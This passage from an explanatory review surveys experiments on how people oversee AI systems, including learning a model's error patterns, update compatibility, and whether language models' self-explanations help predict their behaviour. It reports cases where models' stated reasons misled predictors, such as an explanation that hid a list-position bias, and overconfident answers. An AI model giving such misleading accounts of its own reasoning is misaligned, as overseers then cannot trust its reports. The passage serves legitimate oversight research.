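Each version of the game had 25 players. Players scored higher when a single description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

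Players improved over time when Marvin's errors stayed within one group of objects, even when Marvin was wrong about only 70 or 85 per cent of that group. But when Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the group and 15 per cent of everything else, the share of players who chose the better action stayed close to half and hardly improved.

The payments may have been part of the difficulty. Outside the error-prone group, accepting Marvin's judgement in this version earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there. A player who followed the best strategy would still have regularly lost 16 cents, which could easily have convinced her that the strategy was wrong.

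These results probably make learning look easier than it is, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players. But the results suggest that two equally accurate systems can differ greatly in how easy they are to oversee. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

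### Updates that move the errors

When a developer improves a system, what an overseer has learned about it can become false. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter version of the paper, gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. Unless someone tells her, she will keep trusting predictions about elderly patients that she now needs to check.

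The researchers tested this with Marvin in a game of 150 rounds. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For others, it also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right. Compared with no update, players did better when the update only removed errors and worse when it introduced new ones.

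An update that makes Marvin more accurate can still lower a player's earnings. Before the update, a player who knows exactly when Marvin fails accepts the 80 per cent of judgements that are correct and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. Suppose the update moves all of Marvin's errors to objects on which she trusts its judgement. If she keeps her old habits, she presses the button for 20 per cent of objects, accepts correct judgements on 65 per cent and accepts wrong ones on 15 per cent. Her average falls to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round. If the update had only removed errors, the same habits would still earn her 3.2 cents.

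Ordinary training often produces new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained one set of models on 200 records and another on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They then measured compatibility, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

The new models performed better overall, but their compatibility was at most 0.76. A model that predicted hospital deaths had the lowest compatibility, 0.40, meaning that it misclassified 60 per cent of the cases the old model had got right.

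The researchers' remedy is to train the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the new model more compatible but can make it less accurate. In the tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility reduced performance more.

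### Telling people where the system fails

A developer who knows where a system fails can tell people, so they don't have to learn it from their own mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* gives the example of a notice that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53 per cent of the time. Fixing the filter would be better, but fixing one fault often causes others, and the data needed to train a better model may be hard to get.

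Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of an AI's weaknesses on 225 people in three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI after reading that it was 90 per cent accurate, and 25 had help from the same AI along with the descriptions. Each person classified 30 items. Ten of these came from two groups of items on which the AI did much worse than usual, and the descriptions appeared beside these ten.

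The descriptions raised accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items with descriptions, and followed its advice more often on the rest, where it was more accurate. However, the benefits varied between tasks. A description adds little if the AI's mistake is already obvious, or if people can't supply the right answer themselves. For example, someone who knows that an AI has misidentified a bird still has to identify it, whereas a fake-review detector has only two possible answers, so anyone who knows it is wrong also knows the right one. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

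The increased reliance on the AI for items without descriptions could be dangerous in practice. If the developer has missed a serious fault, an overseer may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the output is correct.

### Learned rules and onboarding

Training can also teach people a system's weaknesses. In an earlier experiment by members of Mozannar's team, participants looked at groups of cases in which an AI did much better or much worse than people, and described each group in their own words. Only half described the groups accurately. That half performed significantly better afterwards, though they may have been more attentive to begin with.

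In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues automated the descriptions:

1. They record how people decide on their own, and when people rely on the AI without any training.
2. A program converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar images or texts lie close together, and searches for regions where people should change their habits.
3. A language model describes each region in words. The program finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.
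4. New users learn the resulting rules in a training session, which the researchers call onboarding.

The program scores a region by how many mistakes a rule would prevent:

gain = people's loss with their present habits − their loss if they followed the rule

Suppose the AI gets 60 of 100 foggy road images right and people on their own get 80 right. A rule to ignore the AI in fog prevents 20 mistakes if everyone has been relying on it, but none if everyone already ignores it. The method therefore looks for false beliefs about when to rely on the AI, not just for places where the AI performs badly.

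Onboarding raised people's accuracy by 5.2 per cent when they had to detect traffic lights in noisy road images, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Showing people the program's recommendations about when to use the AI, without onboarding, made their answers to the MMLU questions worse. The results may have differed between tasks because people who ignore the AI can look harder at a noisy image, but may only be able to guess the answer to an unfamiliar question.

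### Expecting the system to decide as a person would

Before people learn anything about a classifier, they tend to expect it to make the same judgements they do. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. For example, someone who recognises a dog in a photograph of a husky in the snow might predict that the classifier will also answer "dog", when it actually answers "wolf".

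The researchers measured fidelity, which is how often people correctly predict the classifier's answer. Fidelity was higher when the classifier was right than when it was wrong, which is consistent with belief projection. This is a serious problem for oversight, because the classifier's errors are what an overseer most needs to catch.

Belief projection probably occurred in the apartment experiments too. People who couldn't see the formula guessed the model would price the three-bathroom apartment lower than it did, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout into account, as they did. Yet they corrected the model's mistake better than people who saw the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that having just written down a low price helped them settle on a lower one themselves. A false belief about the model may therefore have improved their decisions.

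Yang and colleagues used Bayesian Teaching to counter belief projection. The method applies the same reasoning as the robot demonstrations described earlier, selecting examples from the classifier's training data that should lead an observer to expect the classifier's actual answer. For the husky, these might be photographs of wolves, nearly all taken in snow. The selected examples raised fidelity. The method could also predict which examples would lower it, so someone could use it to choose misleading ones.

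Higher overall fidelity doesn't necessarily help an overseer. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and people correctly predict its answer for 76 of those and for 4 of the 20 it gets wrong, so their fidelity is 80 per cent. Examples that taught them to predict all 80 correct answers would raise it to 84 per cent, but they would be no better at anticipating the classifier's mistakes.

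### Committing to an answer first

Another approach is to design interfaces that make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied such features, which they call cognitive forcing functions. For example, an interface can require people to give their own answer before it shows them the AI's. These features significantly reduced overreliance compared with just showing people an explanation.

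But people tended to perform better with systems they trusted and liked less. People with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, also benefited disproportionately. An organisation can't assume this kind of interface will help the overseers who are least inclined to check.

The apartment experiments give some support to answering first. Showing people the formula caused no measurable harm when they had estimated the prices before seeing the model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that professionals who use decision aids should do the same. This evidence is indirect because it compares separate experiments that also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice.

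In a pilot study for that experiment, participants gave their own estimate for each apartment and then saw the model's prediction before moving on to the next. People who could see the two-feature formula soon made first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions than other people's were (p < 0.001), probably because they had learned the formula and begun to use it themselves. The researchers solved this problem by collecting all the first estimates before anyone saw the model. An overseer who works with the same system every day can't do that, and her first answers may gradually come to include the system's mistakes.

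## Experiments with language models: predicting what the model will do

An overseer can learn from experience where a fake-review detector fails, because it does only one task. A language model can do thousands of tasks, too many for anyone to try in advance, so people see how well it does a few and guess how it will do on the rest.

### What people expect after seeing an answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make this guess. Each survey participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 sets ranging from law to logic puzzles.

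For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the model's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. BERT predicted that people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). For example, people doubt a model's chemistry if it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but learn little about its chemistry if it answers correctly.

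People can reasonably predict how a person will do on one question from their answer to another, because someone who fails easy questions will usually fail hard ones. Language models are less regular. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but got a basic sum wrong. People who had seen a correct answer to the economics question had become more confident that the model would get the sum right.

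A better model can therefore give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. On an exam with 100 questions of each type, the first model would get 100 right and the second would get 200. But a user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all 300 questions, and 100 of the answers will be wrong. If she gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, it will make no mistakes.

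Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations would match each model's performance, and varied the penalty for expecting a model to succeed when it fails. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the worst (0.466). For a user who requires 99 per cent, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 against 0.379).

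The reversal is much smaller than the original lead, and with 500 sampled pairs of questions it may be partly chance. The expectations also came from BERT's model of the survey answers, not from people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how likely people think a model is to correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. Judging by the figures, they would put that chance at a little over 60 per cent for any of the eight models. There is therefore firmer evidence that people were poor at anticipating the failures of every model, strong or weak.

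Later experiments also found that people generalise badly about AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than those of generative AI. The paper also describes a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux, which found that people expect a language model to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. This resembles the belief projection that Yang and colleagues observed with image classifiers.

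*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants carried their expectations of the AI from one kind of task to the next. They seemed to judge it as a single agent, good or bad overall. A chatbot that writes poems and checks tax returns in the same window may encourage this, and the paper suggests showing the AI's reliability separately for each kind of task.

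### The counterfactual simulation test

A language model can also explain its answers, and the explanation might tell people what to expect next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the older counterfactual simulation test to explanations that a model writes freely in its own words. One of their examples shows how it works:

1. The researchers ask the model a question. GPT-4 answered yes when they asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca.
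2. The model explains its answer. GPT-4 wrote that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
3. The researchers change the question, in this case to whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
4. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. Here, the natural prediction is yes.
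5. The researchers put the changed question to the model and check the prediction. GPT-4 answered no, so the prediction was wrong.
6. For a control, a predictor makes the same prediction without the explanation. The difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped.

GPT-4's explanation was true and sensible, but it gave readers a false belief about GPT-4. Across the study, people's plausibility ratings for explanations were almost uncorrelated with how accurately the explanations let them predict the model (r = 0.012). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

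People who read GPT-4's explanations predicted its answers to yes-or-no questions correctly 81 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5. These figures cover only the changed questions that people thought the explanation settled, a little over half of them. Chen and colleagues also left out the sixth step, so their figures don't show whether people would have predicted just as well from the answer alone, as they might have done for the pork belly.

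### People gained confidence but little accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations, as a control, and then with them. They also gave the test to two language models, one weaker and one stronger, which they call judges.

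People's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. An overseer whose confidence rose that much would probably check less, although she could predict the model hardly any better than before.

How the researchers changed the question made a large difference. They had language models write some of the new questions and made others by following rules from linguistics, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, swapping "all" for "some", or adding background facts.

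| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "All", "most" or "some" swapped | 82% | 84% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |

In the last row, the new question contradicts something the first one took for granted. One such question asks whether the president would visit Berlin if France had a president instead of a king. People did worse than chance on these questions, even with the explanation. Their comments suggest that this was because the explanation described the original situation and often didn't mention the changed condition. At the top of the table, many people assumed that a small change in wording would leave the answer the same. They were usually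 right, so the explanation could add little.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. But sometimes a persuasive detail led participants away from a correct first guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The two model judges gained far more than people did. Across explanations from three language models, the weaker judge's accuracy rose by 30 to 32 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by 15 to 16. The judges could decline to predict when they thought the material didn't settle the answer, whereas people had to guess every time. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored only 40.5 per cent without explanations, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. Part of the judges' improvement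 may therefore come from being more willing to guess.

The explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat the model's first answer, especially when that answer was wrong. For changed questions written by language models, they did so about 20 to 30 percentage points less often.

### How much of the remaining error an explanation removes

A predictor who is already right 90 per cent of the time can't improve by 15 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the most that was possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

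NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means that the explanations removed every wrong prediction, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised accuracy from 74.0 to 81.4 per cent. This was a gain of 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, so the NSG was 28 per cent. For the much smaller Qwen 3 4B, accuracy also rose by 7.4 points, from 69.3 to 76.7 per cent, but the possible gain was 30.7 points, so the NSG was only 24 per cent.

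The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven sets of records. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, predicted whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its prediction. The changed question described another patient from the same data who differed in at most two features, such as age. Using real patients avoided the impossible combinations of symptoms that can arise when a program edits a description.

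Five language models made the predictions, and no people took part. Four of the five were also among the 18 models that explained themselves. The explanations from every model improved the predictors' average accuracy, with an NSG between 11 and 37 per cent. In the Qwen family, larger models explained themselves better, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

The improvement also depended on the predictor. The table shows each predictor's accuracy, the resulting NSG, and how often the predictor predicted a change when the answer stayed the same.

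| Predictor | Accuracy without → with explanation | NSG | False changes without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% → 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% → 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% → 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% → 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% → 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% → 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% → 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% → 11.8% |

The two most accurate predictors gained least from the explanations, even after the adjustment for room to improve. The last column suggests one reason, which is that the weaker predictors too readily assumed a new patient would get a different answer, and the explanations reduced this tendency. People may not share this tendency. Many participants in Hong and Roth's study instead expected the same answer again, so they might gain less from the same explanations.

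Mayne and colleagues also tested whether an explanation has to come from the model itself to help predict its behaviour. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

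The averages include some bad cases. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

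Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the NSG on moral dilemmas was −30 per cent, so predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

### Highlighted evidence and written reasons

An explanation can also come from a separate program that tests which parts of the input affected the answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared this method with explanations that models write themselves. Three small language models each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Each small model could also reply that the passage didn't contain the answer.

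The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
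| Model's explanation after it answered | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Pointing to the most influential sentence helped a good deal, but pointing to single words had almost no effect. The benefit nearly disappeared when another language model rewrote the evidence as a smoother sentence. Developers who rewrite technical output to make it more pleasant to read may remove what made it useful.

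Step-by-step reasoning helped most. For example, one question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The model noted this in its reasoning, and GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. In another case, GPT-5 mini first correctly predicted that the model would name the man who had supposedly poisoned a ruler. After reading the reasoning, which included his name, it wrongly switched to predicting no answer.

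Much of this reasoning was informative about the passage rather than the particular model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average.

Other studies did not find this advantage of step-by-step reasoning over later explanations. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, and neither did Hong and Roth with their yes-or-no questions. Mayne and colleagues compared the Qwen 3 models' private reasoning with the explanations the models gave users, and found that predictors did better with the explanations. The private reasoning was more than five times as long, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

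### Explaining unexpected behaviour in everyday use

The tasks so far had short answers and were easy to vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied unexpected behaviour in a wide range of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Their method has four steps:

1. They run a model 30 times on each prompt.
2. An investigator, which is another language model, looks for something odd in the responses.
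3. The investigator suggests possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and runs the model again.
4. A separate model checks whether the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

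The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor reads the transcript (the full prompt and response) and decides whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, such as whether renaming the inputs would prevent the mistake in this example. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour becomes at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as making no difference if the effect is 15 points or less. The edits that made no difference are hard to rule out, because the investigator thought each one was promising enough to try.

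Five language models of different strengths predicted what a studied model would do, with and without that model's own explanation of its behaviour. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model studied, Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to write better explanations, using tens of thousands of the investigator's reports as examples. The trained models learned to name specific causes and describe experiments that would confirm them. These explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations sounded confident and included precise details, but they were often wrong.

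The researchers also gave a strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe a model's internal representations in words. None of them improved its predictions. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the odd behaviour, but rarely connected them. A language model checked one tool's descriptions and found an explicit statement of cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered.

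A model's visible reasoning can point to the wrong cause too. In one conversation, a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it described the show as having been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A user who believed the stated reason would have expected the show's position not to matter.

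### Why the results disagree

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A patient's record contains a handful of features, so if the explanation is that the model relied on chest pain, the predictor has a rule to apply to the next patient. A long conversation contains hundreds of details that might have caused an odd response, and an explanation that doesn't identify the right one may not help predict the effect of a particular edit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why they found no benefit and Mayne and colleagues did.

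The two studies also selected their cases differently. One study included its everyday cases because the model had done something unexpected in them. Most of a model's decisions about patients, however, may follow familiar medical reasoning that it can easily put into words. An overseer needs explanations most when a model behaves unexpectedly, so the lack of benefit in the everyday cases matters more to her than a good average on routine decisions.

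How well a predictor does without help also matters. Suppose explanations point to the right prediction in 70 of 100 cases, and the predictor always follows them. A weak predictor who would have been right 60 times alone improves to 70, while a strong one falls from 80 to 70. This would produce the pattern seen with the trained explanations. Whether explanations help an overseer therefore depends on how well she could have predicted the model without them, and whether she can tell when to ignore them.

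An explanation must also add something to what the predictor can already see. Claude Opus 4.8 can guess many likely causes from a transcript, so an explanation that repeats the obvious one doesn't help it. The model being studied might have information about itself that an outsider lacks, but the evidence for this is mixed. Replacing a model's explanations with those of other models lowered the NSG by only 2 to 4 points. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

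### What model predictors can show about people

When another model predicts better with an explanation, the explanation must either contain useful information or correct a systematic error in the predictor's guesses. This matters because a person can't learn much from an explanation without useful information. Using models as predictors also makes large studies practical. Mayne and colleagues tested 7,000 pairs of questions on each of 18 models, which would have required a very large number of human participants.

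A person may skim an explanation, misunderstand it or refuse to believe it, and people start with different expectations than models do. So when an explanation helps a model predict behaviour more accurately, that doesn't show that it improves a person's mental model. An explanation that doesn't help Claude Opus 4.8 could still help someone who couldn't follow the transcript without it.

Researchers have checked how closely language models' predictions match people's, with conflicting results. Chen and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 what an explanation implied about the answer to a changed question. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.49 compared with 0.50, on a scale that allows for chance agreement). But in Hong and Roth's 2026 study, the model judge and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60 per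 cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both had guessed yes or no with equal probability.

The instructions given to participants may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues required participants to pass an exam and told them to follow the explanation wherever it applied. This made their predictions more consistent, but a user at home gets no such training and can draw on whatever else she believes about the model.

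Model predictors also can't show how an explanation affects a person's confidence. If Hong and Roth had tested only the two judges, they would have found that explanations improved accuracy by 15 to 32 points, but missed that people became much more confident while their accuracy barely improved.

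## Experiments with language models: judging whether an answer is right

A person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together needs to know whether that answer is right, not to predict the chatbot's other answers. She often has only the chatbot's own words to judge by. The answer's length and tone can change how much she believes it without helping her tell whether it is right.

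### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can give it a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigns to each option. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability, which they call model confidence, with readers' confidence in the same answers.

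GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They did not see the models' confidence.

The researchers scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. For calibration error, they sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

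calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If a reader is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and six are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A reader who gives every answer 50 per cent, when half are right, has no calibration error, but the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

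| | Model confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

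Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers' main mistake was overestimating how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the answers.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination scores were 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest).

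The last column of the table comes from this second experiment. Each explanation said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched that probability. Both measures improved for all three models.

No participant used an interface that matched the wording throughout. The researchers also chose the cut-off points between the three phrases to get the best scores on the same data, but the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.20 and discrimination was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

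Matching the wording did not improve readers' own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. As with the misidentified birds, readers who doubted an answer often had no better one. An overseer may benefit more, because she can reject a doubtful answer or pass it to a specialist.

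Wording that matches the model's confidence is also only as reliable as that confidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks, where readers most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers told the models to state their confidence, an average of 47 per cent of the confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

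*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt about its answers to medical questions. The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could consult any source. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the phrase was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but".

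The first-person phrases made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. They still accepted some wrong answers, but apparently fewer than people who saw no expressions of doubt. Impersonal phrases had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The researchers added these phrases at random, so an answer that expressed doubt was no more likely to be wrong. People became more accurate because they relied less on a system that was right only half the time. With a better system, the same caution could make them less accurate. Suppose a participant who looks up the answer herself is right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with accepting the AI's answer, looking it up raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points if the AI is right 50 per cent of the time, but lowers it by 20 points if the AI is right 90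 per cent of the time. Random expressions of doubt can lower trust, but they can help readers choose which answers to check only if they appear more often when the model is wrong.

Users can check a language model's answers against sources. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the interface also provided sources, or when the explanation was inconsistent.

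### Which kinds of help raters can use

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested separately which parts of an AI's answer help people judge facts. They built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind to assist raters, the people whose judgements developers use to train and evaluate models. The raters decided whether single sentences from Gemini's answers, such as one stating that certain nutrients fertilise algae, were accurate.

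The fact-checker searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, gives its reasons and reaches a verdict. It does this 50 times for each sentence. Its final verdict is the most common one, and its confidence is the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict.

Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right on only 60.5 per cent, while a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3 per cent. The researchers therefore wanted people to judge these sentences.

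They tested ten versions of the interface on separate groups averaging 72 people each. The table gives results for the 280 difficult sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from raters without help.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
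| Search results and selected quotations | Higher (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Quotations and reasons, with or without confidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasons and verdict | Higher (86%) | Lower |
| Quotations, reasons, verdict and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

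Raters with search results and quotations were right 73.3 per cent of the time overall, against 67.3 per cent without help (p = 0.023). No other version clearly raised overall accuracy. Adding reasons and a verdict made raters much more accurate when the AI was right, but their overall accuracy was 69.8 per cent, which implies that they were right only about 45 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this overreliance, a term they use only when help makes raters less accurate than they would have been without it.

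Raters overrelied on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Displaying the AI's confidence didn't prevent this either, although the confidence was at most 62 per cent for all of these sentences and the display described even 65 per cent as low. Offering raters the chance to double their hourly pay by being accurate made little difference, and they still overrelied on the full explanation with a verdict. In contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a bonus reduced overreliance. The results may differ because raters who can't easily check a claim can't earn the bonus by trying harder.

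The advantage of quotations over other kinds of help is less certain than their advantage over no help. Raters who saw quotations did significantly better than those who saw a verdict with a confidence level or two opposing cases, but not significantly better than the other assisted groups. Their advantage over raters with no help would also not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. There is stronger evidence that a verdict backed by reasons causes overreliance (p < 0.001).

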